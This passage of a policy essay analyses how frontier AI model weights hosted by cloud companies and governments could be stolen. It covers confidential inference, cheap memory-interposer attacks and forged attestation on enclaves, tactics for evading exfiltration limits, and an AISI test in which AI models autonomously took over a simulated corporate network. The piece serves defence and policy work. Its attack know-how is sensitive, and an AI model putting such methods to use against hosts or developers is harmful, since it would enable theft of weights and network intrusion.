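The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence that criminals and hobbyists haven't stolen a frontier model than that intelligence services or rival companies haven't. Criminals would probably want to sell a stolen model, and a hobbyist might post it for fame, so their thefts would tend to become public. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the leakers published the files. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret and could run the model on its own machines for years. A rival company could study a stolen model and release only what it had learned.

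Discovery would then depend on somebody noticing the copying. One victim discovered the email thefts because it had paid for better logs and built its own alarm. Journalists exposed the escorts and the use of Mythos. The developer often cannot check for copying itself, whether its model runs on Bedrock or on a classified network.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one theft in five becomes public. The chance that three thefts would all stay secret is then

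0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or slightly better than even. Nobody knows the real rate, and for a capable state it could be well below one in five. An empty record is therefore compatible with no thefts and with several.

A host or developer that did discover a theft would also have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could frighten customers and investors and show other thieves which defenses had failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. The Board needed months of questioning to establish how little Microsoft knew about its own stolen key. The Trump administration has since disbanded the Board.

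## Safeguards for weights on another party's hardware

The weights that leaked from Meta and Mistral were unencrypted files, and the people who had them were probably allowed to use them. A developer using another company's machines can try to prevent such leaks by sending the host an encrypted file that only an isolated part of a chip can decrypt. It can also limit how fast data leaves the site, count the copies of the weights and require inspections. The host itself is the hardest thief to stop because it controls the servers' software and can open the machines at any time.

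### How confidential inference works

Confidential inference uses confidential computing to keep the weights protected while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in detail. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular, and this is the paper that Habryka cited in his case against Anthropic's hosts.) The procedure has six steps:

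1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the host, which can keep it in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, in an isolated part of the machine called an enclave. The hardware keeps everything else on the machine, including the operating system, out of the enclave's memory.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader's code and signs a report that contains it. This is attestation. The report also includes a new public key, which lets others encrypt messages that only this enclave can read.
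4. The enclave sends the report to a key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the developer approved. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it over.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.
6. When the developer closes a site or finds a flaw in the loader, it removes that version from the approved list, and the service refuses the next request.

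Even after the last step, an enclave that already has the decrypted weights can keep answering requests until someone restarts it, unless its software also has to check in regularly, as it does on Google's connected Gemini servers. The step still matters because if the key service still approves an old loader with a known flaw, a thief can start that loader, obtain the key and use the flaw to get the weights out.

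Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few machines for months at a time, but would be awkward for a popular model whose host adds and removes machines all day.

The developer has to trust the loader not to leak weights, and the host has to trust it not to leak customers' prompts. Both can read the source code, but whoever compiles it could add something. The most direct solution is a build process that gives an identical result every time, so that each company can build the program itself and compare the results.

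### Where the key service runs

The design depends on who can change the rules for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service, in the developer's account | Convenient, and may support attestation already | The host can technically reach it, and a thief with the developer's administrator account can edit the rules |
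| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | The host cannot edit the rules | The developer has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The first option is the easiest and gives the least protection against the host. It is also vulnerable to the kind of failure that allowed the email thefts at Microsoft, where a forged identity was enough to open accounts. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage and grant themselves permission to decrypt them, without needing access to an enclave.

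Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. An air-gapped site can use the second option only if the developer's machine is on the same closed network, but the customer would then be responsible for securing a machine meant to protect the weights from the customer.

### What it stops and what it leaves

Confidential inference works well against a curious administrator. Someone who signs in to the host machine and copies its memory gets encrypted data, as does someone who copies the storage account or steals a disk. The method should also limit what a thief could do with a hijacked account in the host's control plane. The thief might shut machines down or duplicate them, but a duplicate would have to pass attestation before it received the decryption key.

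The encrypted file is still worth guarding, because a thief can keep a copy for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. The developer cannot re-encrypt a copy that has already been stolen.

The method also does not protect copies outside the enclave. The developer probably trained the model on machines that held the weights unencrypted, and anyone who obtained an insecure backup from that stage would not need to break into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, or training inside an enclave from the start. Few developers would want to do either, since their researchers need to study and modify the model.

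The loader has to process requests from strangers, and a bug in how it reads them could also let an attacker run code inside the enclave, where the weights are readable. Every software library the developer adds makes such a bug more likely.

The developer also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, which could make any machine look approved if it lost or misused the key that signs attestation reports. Chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia come from a different company than the host, but Amazon and Google design some of their own. A developer that accepts Amazon's attestation for Amazon hardware in an Amazon data center is protected against individual Amazon employees but still has to trust the company.

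AI processors make confidential computing harder. Most confidential computing began on ordinary processors (CPUs), but a large model runs on separate AI processors, so the weights have to travel from one to the other. Nvidia's H100 can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them itself. If an AI processor lacks such features, the host can attach it to a CPU's enclave, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe that approach as not airtight. Their design does not cover the links between AI processors, which a real system would have to protect because a trillion-parameter model needs several processors.

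### Cheap attacks on protected memory

Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for spying on a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spied on this traffic with equipment built from secondhand parts for less than $1,000. The attack, published in October 2025, extends WireTap, their earlier attack on older machines. Another team had recently shown a similar attack, Battering RAM.

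All of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine and control of its main software. Most burglars would not have that control, but a host already does.

| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50 | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory |
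| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), those two affected its third-generation Xeon processors, and the TEE.fail attack extended the problem to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues also broke the protection on AMD's Zen 5 server chips.

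The weakness comes from a design compromise in the chips. Intel's earlier enclaves, on ordinary computers, could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory, but servers need about a terabyte. To cover that much, the manufacturers gave up some of the stronger guarantees. In the version that Chuang and colleagues attacked, the same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result. An observer who sees enough of the encrypted data can match patterns to known values and gradually recover a secret.

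*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot tell whether the data is current. The researchers built a device that blocks selected writes to memory, so the machine keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. On Intel's servers, they could read a protected virtual machine's memory and make a rogue machine pass attestation as an approved one. An optional Intel setting should prevent the reading but not the false attestation. The people they list as possibly able to get the necessary access include data center staff, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and authorities who can compel access, all of whom are relevant to weights hosted abroad.

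None of these teams reported taking a frontier model. During inference, the weights sit mostly in the AI processor's own memory, which an interposer on the server's memory does not reach. But some designs first decrypt the weights on the CPU and re-encrypt them for the AI processor, so the weights pass through the kind of memory these devices attack. The security blog Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by analyzing encrypted memory.

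Forged attestation is probably the bigger danger. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to prove its identity. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran software without protection while appearing to have it. A key service that accepted a forged attestation would send the decryption key for the weights to a machine that an attacker could read. If the service approves any genuine chip, that machine could be outside the host's building.

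A developer can close that gap by listing the individual chips that may receive the key, or by checking where they are. Chuang and colleagues recommend both, and report that some blockchain companies have started to do it. This helps against a thief elsewhere when the data center is honest, but not against an attacker who owns an approved machine.

### What the manufacturers answered

Intel replied that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a repost of an October 2025 article. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future because Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption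 on existing chips with an update.

The manufacturers and the cloud companies advertise confidential computing as a way to keep data from the cloud provider itself, which has physical access to all of its machines. The manufacturers are right that they never promised complete protection against physical tampering, and their documentation makes this fairly clear. But a developer that took the advertising literally would have overestimated its protection against the provider, the party it was worried about.

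Fixes have come faster for other flaws. AMD issued firmware updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack, even though it considered that attack out of scope too (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Flaws that need no physical access are more urgent because a dishonest host could exploit them remotely on many machines at once. One such flaw, Fabricked, let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation on AMD servers with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the main server fixes to November and December 2025, some months before the researchers published their findings.

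Attestation is part of the remedy for flaws of that kind. The signed report includes the firmware version, so a key service can refuse any machine that the host has not updated. But new flaws keep appearing. *Mior*, published in September 2026, showed a new way to corrupt the same internal routing and get around AMD's protection again, and *SKYFALL* showed how privileged software could recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines. A developer that relies on these chips should expect repeated rounds of patching and checking.

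Intel is retiring SGX, the older of its two enclave technologies, and concentrating on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (2026). The switch will not solve the problem by itself, because the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both work against TDX.

### Cost and use in 2026

Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle. In 2024 a team at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, found that confidential computing slowed Nvidia's H100 generation of processors by less than 7% for most typical requests and by close to zero for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the AI processor, so large models, which spend more of their time computing, slowed down less. A host that lost the full 7% would need about 1,075 processors to do the work of 1,000.

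Phala has an interest in a low number. A frontier model on dozens of connected processors may behave differently, and there seems to be no public measurement for a system of that size. Engineering time may well cost more than processors, because the developer must maintain the loader, the key service and the list of approved versions for every type of chip it uses.

There is little public evidence that anyone applies the full method to frontier weights. The clearest cases are Google's connected Gemini servers and Cirrascale's air-gapped one. Amazon's Mantle engine and Apple's service on Google Cloud have related protections, but both companies' promises cover customers' data, not weights.

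Anthropic helped write the design but has not publicly confirmed that the design protects Claude at any of its hosts, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable about GPT. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives a probability of about 70% that both companies will launch systems of this type by mid-2027. The forecast suggests that neither had done so at the time.

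The variety of chips is one likely reason. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack article by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that each type of chip has its own security design. It adds that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data center that runs them. A developer that adds a host to get more chips may therefore also add a type of chip with weaker protection.

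### Limits on outgoing traffic

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 included limits on outgoing network traffic, which the company called preliminary. The machines that hold the weights send out mostly text, which is far smaller than the weights, so a cap on outgoing data can slow down copying of the model without disrupting the service.

A terabyte is 8,000,000,000,000 bits. The time to copy it out depends on the speed of the connection:

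8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10 megabits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

A thief could finish overnight at the higher speed but would need more than a week at the lower one, which gives the security team time to notice an unusual flow of data and cut it off. The limit therefore does little unless someone is monitoring the traffic, and Anthropic described its controls as a way to detect and block suspicious traffic as well as to slow it.

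A limit on outgoing data is hard to set because it must leave room for answers to customers. A token is about four bytes of text, so 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 310,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for one machine. Split among the 1,400 racks that the first phase of Stargate UAE could power, that is about 220 tokens per second per rack, far below what each can produce. A large site therefore needs a higher limit, and a thief could try to hide stolen weights in the extra traffic. The operator can cap each machine separately or route all traffic through a few gateways that check whether it looks like answers to customers.

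The limit also has to apply at every site, because a thief will use whichever one does not enforce it. Even if ten sites all enforce it, a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each, which cuts the time needed from 9.3 days to about 22 hours. To catch this, someone has to add up the traffic across sites, and it is not obvious who would do that when the sites belong to three cloud companies and a government. On a service like Bedrock, Amazon runs the network and would have to set and monitor the limit on the developer's behalf.

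None of this applies to a person who removes a drive. Someone who carries a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at more than 13 gigabits per second, over a thousand times the lower limit, and no network monitor records it. Encryption defends against this, provided the drive never held a readable copy.

### Registers, audits, staff and older models

A developer cannot protect copies of the weights it has lost track of. A register would record where each copy is, who administers the machine, who holds the key and the deadline for deleting the copy. Keeping the register is simple for three sites but hard for a cloud service that starts and stops machines automatically. Confidential inference would help as a side effect, because the key service can log which chip receives each key. That log is a fairly complete list of the machines that could read the weights, but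 it would not include unencrypted backups, so the developer would still need to search for them.

The host has to help keep the register accurate, and audit rights let the developer check that it is. Cloud companies normally show customers a certificate or an outside auditor's report, which covers the company's general practices but may not cover the machines that run a particular model. A developer would want to inspect those machines, read the access records and visit at short notice. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. AI developers have no such law to rely on, so they have to negotiate for these rights. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI has obtained them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

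The host knows when the auditor is there, so audits are better at finding carelessness, such as an old key or a missing log, than at finding a theft that executives have approved. Audits may still be worthwhile for the developer, because carelessness seems to have caused more trouble so far.

A useful rule for vetting a host's staff would cover anyone who can give instructions to the machines, directly or through someone else, as well as technicians who replace parts. Microsoft's escorts had clearances, but the engineers in China who told them what to type did not. Background checks are less useful where the developer cannot read the records or where the local government could itself be recruiting insiders.

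Withholding the newest model is the safeguard that depends least on the host. If a site has weaker chips, no audit rights or a government that might seize it, the developer can send an older or smaller model and serve the strongest one from somewhere else. Anthropic already does something like this by keeping Fable and Mythos off Azure's machines, although it has not given security as the reason. An older model may still be dangerous, however, if a thief removes its safeguards.

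### What the EU code asks for

Several of these measures appear in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

The security measures apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. The code has a similar exemption for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so a developer's older models may become exempt while they are still on sale. For models that remain covered, the developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

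Signatories agree to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that holds the weights, and to set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They also agree to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys in dedicated security chips, and decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. They agree to use confidential computing "as appropriate". They must also restrict who can enter the data centers, have the sites inspected for unauthorized people and devices, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights.

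This is more specific than anything in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy. The register would answer many of the questions about where copies are, but it is internal, so outsiders will not see it. Signatories can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives them considerable discretion, particularly over confidential computing. The code does not bar weights from being held in any country.

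The duties fall on the company that provides the model, wherever its copies are. When Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic therefore has to register devices that Amazon owns. Amazon may replace those devices without telling Anthropic, unless their contract requires it to report replacements.

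## Does selling widely make a large developer harder to secure?

Hosting arrangements differ in who could steal a copy of the weights and what the developer could do about it. Many details about encryption keys are not public, and the last column is a judgment about who has both a way to reach the weights and a reason to steal them.

| Case | Building owner | Administrator | Key holder | Governing law | Can the developer monitor or revoke? | Likeliest attacker |
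|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Not public, probably Amazon | US, plus each country with a copy | Barely; it relies on Amazon and the contract | Hackers with a stolen administrator account |
| Claude on Azure machines | Microsoft | Microsoft the hardware, Anthropic the model | Not public; Anthropic could hold them | US, plus any other country with a copy | Yes, through the software it runs | Hackers with a stolen account at either company |
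| o3 at Los Alamos | US government | The laboratory | Almost certainly the laboratory | US | No, though it reviews how the laboratory uses the model | A cleared employee working for a foreign state |
| Claude Gov | Not public | Partner platforms, including Palantir's | Not public | US | No | A foreign intelligence service, through a contractor |
| Gemini, connected server | Customer | Google the software, customer the hardware | Not public | Customer's country and US | Yes; the model stops after 30 minutes without contact | Someone left alone with the server |
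| Gemini, air-gapped server | Customer or partner | Google, a partner or both | Not public | Customer's country and US | No; Google can only withhold new versions | The customer's staff or government |
| Stargate UAE (planned) | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Not public | UAE and US | Probably, if OpenAI runs the machines | The host state, or a foreign service with a source inside |

Someone trying to steal Claude's weights could target Amazon's administrators, Anthropic's accounts on Azure or a Pentagon contractor, and each route requires different skills. Every new hosting arrangement gives the thief another option. It raises the chance of theft more if the new copy has weaknesses that the old copies didn't.

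### The attacker's choice

A developer has to protect every copy of a model because a thief needs only one. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists this among the attacker's advantages, along with the number of possible ways in and the budgets of states. (Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.) RAND advises keeping few copies for the same reason. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly suggests that a merged AI project might be easier to protect than separate ones because it has less surface area to attack.

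A short formula shows how the risk could grow. Suppose each site has the same yearly chance p of losing its weights, and a theft at one site says nothing about the others. A single site stays safe with probability 1 − p, and all n sites stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows p for any real data center. With an invented value of 0.5% a year, one site gives 0.5%, and thirty sites give

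1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%.

The formula applies only if someone tries every site. A thief who can make only one attempt will pick the worst-guarded site, and the chance of success is then that site's p, however many better sites the developer has. RAND's estimates of an attack's feasibility are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the total chance of success is higher if many operations are likely. Thirty sites are therefore much less secure than one when many attackers try over several years.

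### Why a new host can matter more than a new building

The 14% also depends on the sites failing independently, and sites at the same cloud company don't, because they share a control plane. A better formula separates the risk of a breach there from the risk at each building. Let h be the yearly chance of a control-plane breach that opens all of a host's sites, and s the extra chance that each site adds through its own staff, doors and drives. The chance of a theft is then

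1 − (1 − h) × (1 − s)^n

Take h as 2% and s as 0.05%, both invented for illustration:

| Where the copies are | Calculation | Yearly chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| One host, 30 sites | 1 − 0.98 × 0.9995^30 | 3.5% |
| The same host, 50 sites | 1 − 0.98 × 0.9995^50 | 4.4% |
| The first host with 30 sites, and a second host with one | 1 − 0.98² × 0.9995^31 | 5.4% |

Under these assumptions, one site at a new host adds about twice as much risk as twenty more sites at the existing host, because it brings a second control plane, run by different administrators who can make their own mistakes. The developer would have to add 42 sites at the existing host to add more risk than one site at the new host.

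Other assumptions reverse the result or nearly cancel it. Each row below changes one invented input.

| Change | One host, 30 sites | With 20 more sites there | With one site at a second host instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Each site adds 0.2% instead of 0.05% | 7.7% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| The second host has a breach risk of 0.5% instead of 2% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Half of each host's breach risk comes from a flaw they share | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
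| Only one control-plane breach in four yields the weights | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Adding twenty buildings becomes riskier than adding a second host once each building adds more than about 0.11% risk, or once the second host's breach risk falls below about 0.95%. Neither threshold is extreme, so a developer that expands into badly guarded buildings, or adds a host much more careful than its first, should worry more about the buildings.

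The shared flaw could be a weakness in a chip that both hosts use, or a bug in software that the developer supplies to both. The second host then adds less risk than it seems to, because a thief who knew the flaw could already have used it at the first host. The last row describes a host whose control plane cannot easily reach readable weights, either because confidential computing works or because the host keeps its regions well apart. There is no public information on whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft is closer to that row or to the first row, but the answer probably matters more than the number of regions they offer.

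The simple formula for independent sites fits sealed servers on customers' premises better than it fits clouds, because each bank has its own guards and technicians and no single account opens the servers at every bank. If each server carried the invented annual risk of 0.5%, the combined risk for a hundred servers would be about 39% a year. Google would answer that the sealed design makes the risk per server far lower than that, and it may be right, but the risk would have to be about a hundred times lower for a hundred servers to be as safe as one server at 0.5%.

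### What each party has reason to spend

These probabilities treat each host's security as fixed, but in practice each company decides how much effort to make based on what it stands to lose. Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the image of a walled city to distinguish three cases in which several parties protect something together. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. In the weakest-link case, the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so only the smallest effort counts. Copies of a model's weights are closest to the weakest-link case.

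Each party i chooses an effort x, which costs it c per unit, and receives a value v if the system holds. Varian writes the probability of success as P(min(x₁, x₂)), where P rises with effort but more and more slowly. A party keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains:

v × P′(x) = c

A party gains nothing by putting in more effort than the other party, because the attacker will target the other party instead. The system is therefore only as reliable as the party with the lowest ratio of v to c would choose to make it.

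For example, suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), a simple curve with the right shape. The condition then gives e^(−x) = c/v, so a party acting alone would choose a reliability of 1 − c/v. A developer that values the weights at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort would choose 99%, while a host that values them at 20 times that cost would choose 95%. Together they get 95%, and the developer has no reason to spend more than that level requires.

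A third party with a ratio of 10 would lower everyone's reliability to 90%, whereas one with a ratio of 20 or more would change nothing. Varian proves more generally that reliability falls as differing parties join but stays the same when they are identical. In the probability examples, even an equally careful second host raised the risk, because that calculation gives every host its own chance of bad luck, while Varian's model has one weakest point for the whole system. Both effects are probably real, so a new host adds some risk of bad luck in any case, and one that cares less about security than the others also gives attackers an easier target.

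A host may have less reason than the developer to protect a model's weights. If someone stole Claude through Bedrock, Amazon would lose customers and perhaps its contract, and as an investor in OpenAI it has a stake in GPT as well. But the developer would lose its main asset, while Amazon would lose one product among many and also develops its own models. The textbook chapter *Economics* describes how researchers began to see, around the year 2000, that many security failures came more from wrong incentives among the people who guard a system than from technical errors. A host with a tenth of the developer's stake could plausibly have this problem even if its staff are all honest and competent.

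Varian's analysis also suggests what a contract should contain. Making one side pay for every failure doesn't generally work for a weakest-link system, because both sides have to make an effort, and a party that expects full compensation has less reason to. A negligence rule works better because it sets a level of due care and makes a party that falls short pay the other's losses. A hosting contract would therefore list the required controls and make the host liable if it skipped one. The developer would need a way to detect this, which is another reason to want audit rights. Making effort visible also helps. If each party has to guess what the other is doing, both may settle at a low level of effort, but Varian shows that when one moves first and the other can see its effort, they reach the highest level the less motivated party is willing to make.

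Each extra copy of a model gives a thief another place to steal it, even if every site has several layers of security. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the weakest-link picture, arguing that properly designed secure systems are over-engineered, like planes or bridges, and never built as a chain. A plane has more than one engine so that it can survive losing one. This describes security inside one site well, since a thief may have to defeat the network limits, the login checks and the encryption in turn. A second copy of the model is a useful spare for a customer worried about outages, but it doesn't protect the model from theft.

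Layers can still outweigh copies. RAND's benchmarks ask for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, again inventing the figure, that an attacker gets through any one layer one time in ten:

| Layers at each site | One site | 30 independent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 26% |
| Four | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Thirty sites with four layers of protection each would be safer than a single site with two, so the number of sites is a poor measure of a developer's security without information on how well the host protects each one. The calculation assumes that the layers are independent, but a host's senior administrator may have authority over several of them.

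### Reasons to think wide selling does little harm

A cloud company may simply be better at guarding machines than an AI developer. RAND advises organizations with modest security budgets to rely on established products, because proprietary substitutes are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. Amazon has run data centers for far longer than Anthropic has existed. But this argument works only if the host's copy replaces the developer's. Say the developer's own systems have a 5% yearly risk and the host's have 2%. Moving everything to the host cuts the risk to 2%. Keeping the developer's systems and adding the host raises it:

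1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069

or 6.9%. A developer usually does something closer to adding, because its researchers still need the weights after the sales team has sent a copy to Amazon. Even when they work on rented machines, their accounts and laptops remain a way in.

Selling through three clouds also brings in more money, which a company can spend on guards, engineers and outside testers. In the invented example, moving from one host to two raised the risk from 3.5% to 5.4%. To get back to 3.5%, the extra spending would have to cut every risk at both hosts by a little over a third. That may be possible, but the developer can spend freely only on its own security. It can pay Amazon for dedicated machines or more inspections, but it can't rebuild Amazon's control plane.

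Money also helps less at the highest security levels. RAND found that costs rise steeply from one level to the next, and that some SL5 measures might take years and require help from national security agencies. Its SL5 benchmark keeps weights completely offline except for the copies needed to serve customers, and RAND called for more research on how to protect those copies. The benchmark also puts security well ahead of availability, and bars staff from connecting an outside device even to fix a critical fault. A company with paying customers will find that hard, however many hosts it uses. Against the most capable states, much of the added risk may come from selling the model online at all, and the second and third hosts may add much less.

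A third reply is that the host often has the weights already, in which case resale adds only buildings. On the invented figures, twenty more of them take the risk from 3.5% to 4.4%. But resale can also give more of the host's employees control over the software. If that raised the chance of a breach at the host from 2% to 3%, it would have the same effect as the twenty buildings:

1 − 0.97 × 0.9995^30 ≈ 0.044

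This reply is strongest when the developer still runs the model itself, as on Claude Platform on AWS, and weaker for Bedrock. Habryka's argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* also applies to rented machines, so it does not depend on resale.

Developers can also keep their best models on their own systems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company can end the risk of public misuse by taking a model offline, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. The safety of an unreleased model therefore depends on how well the developer secures its own systems.

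Those systems may matter more than all the hosts together. Suppose that losing the unreleased model would be five times as bad as losing the one on sale, that the developer's own systems have a 2% yearly risk, and that the hosts have the 5.4% above. Multiplying chance by damage gives

unreleased model: 0.02 × 5 = 0.10

model on sale: 0.054 × 1 = 0.054

In this example, the unreleased model accounts for nearly twice as much expected damage as the one sold through two clouds. The factor of five is also invented, but it is plausible if the unreleased model can speed up the developer's own research. A security team with a limited budget might then reasonably spend more on securing the developer's own building than on another round of inspections at Amazon.

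### Size or sales channel

Large developers tend to sell widely, so risk from their sales channels is easily mistaken for risk from their size. Comparing a small developer that sells through many hosts with a large one that sells through none separates the two effects. In the table below, each developer's own systems and each outside host carry a 2% yearly risk, and each site that serves customers adds 0.05%. These numbers are again only illustrative.

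| Developer | Outside hosts | Sites | Yearly chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sells through three clouds | 3 | 60 | 10.5% |
| Large, sells through one cloud | 1 | 60 | 6.8% |
| Large, serves only from its own sites | 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Small, rents from the same three clouds | 3 | 6 | 8.0% |
| Small, rents from one cloud | 1 | 6 | 4.2% |

The small developer with six sites in three clouds is less secure than the large one with sixty sites of its own. Dropping two clouds would improve the large seller's security more than closing 54 of its 60 sites. On these assumptions, the choice of channels matters more than size, though size still matters.

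The 2% risk assumed for the developer that serves from its own sites is generous, since it may be worse than a cloud company at running sixty data centers. But its risk would have to rise to almost 8% before it did as badly as the large seller. The risk could perhaps be that high at a young company that built its own data centers in a hurry.

Google, which hosts Gemini itself, is the closest real example of a large developer with its own sites. There are also copies of Gemini on customers' premises because Google separately chose to sell to people who won't use its cloud. It could stop selling those servers and still be one of the largest developers in the world. Poolside is far smaller than OpenAI, but it also sells its coding models through Amazon's Bedrock and may depend on Amazon's administrators just as heavily as OpenAI does there.

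Size has two effects that the table leaves out. A large developer may need more chips than any one supplier has, so it may have to use several hosts even if it sells everything through its own website. Its models also attract more thieves. If attackers tried a small developer's systems and hosts only a third as often, and every risk fell in proportion, the small developer in three clouds would face a risk of about 2.7% instead of 8.0%, a larger difference than any in the table.

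That discount may be too large for a company in a shared cloud. Attackers will target Amazon's control plane to steal Claude and GPT whether or not Poolside is there, and someone who gets in can also take a smaller company's model. Small developers therefore share some of the danger that large developers bring to a host, along with the protection that the large developers' fees help pay for.

So a large developer can still be hard to steal from, but customers who want to buy through the cloud they already use, governments that want their own copies, and a shortage of chips all push it toward more hosts. It can resist the first two, though it would lose sales. OpenAI could refuse to install models on other people's air-gapped machines, and Google could limit its sealed servers to old models. The shortage of chips is harder to resist, because a developer without enough machines also has to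 turn customers away from its own service.

### When attacks cost a few hundred dollars

Probabilities like these can go out of date quickly if attacks become cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a test of how well AI models break into a network by themselves. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. Its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

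Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no valid login. It had to take administrative control of the research domain and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

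The conditions favored the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no human or AI was responding to the intrusion, although the machines ran automatic protection. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that guards passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud login systems that most organizations rely on. But the test is not simply an upper limit, because AISI thought that better tools, larger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results.

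The test did not involve stealing a large file, and Amazon's cloud is very different from Zero Energy. A bank's own server room or a closed government network is closer to Zero Energy in design, but lacks the easy starting point. An outsider would first have to get an AI agent, or a person working with one, onto a network that may have no outside connection.

What matters most for a developer with many hosts is the price. Ten attempts at each of 30 sites would cost

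300 attempts × $168 = $50,400

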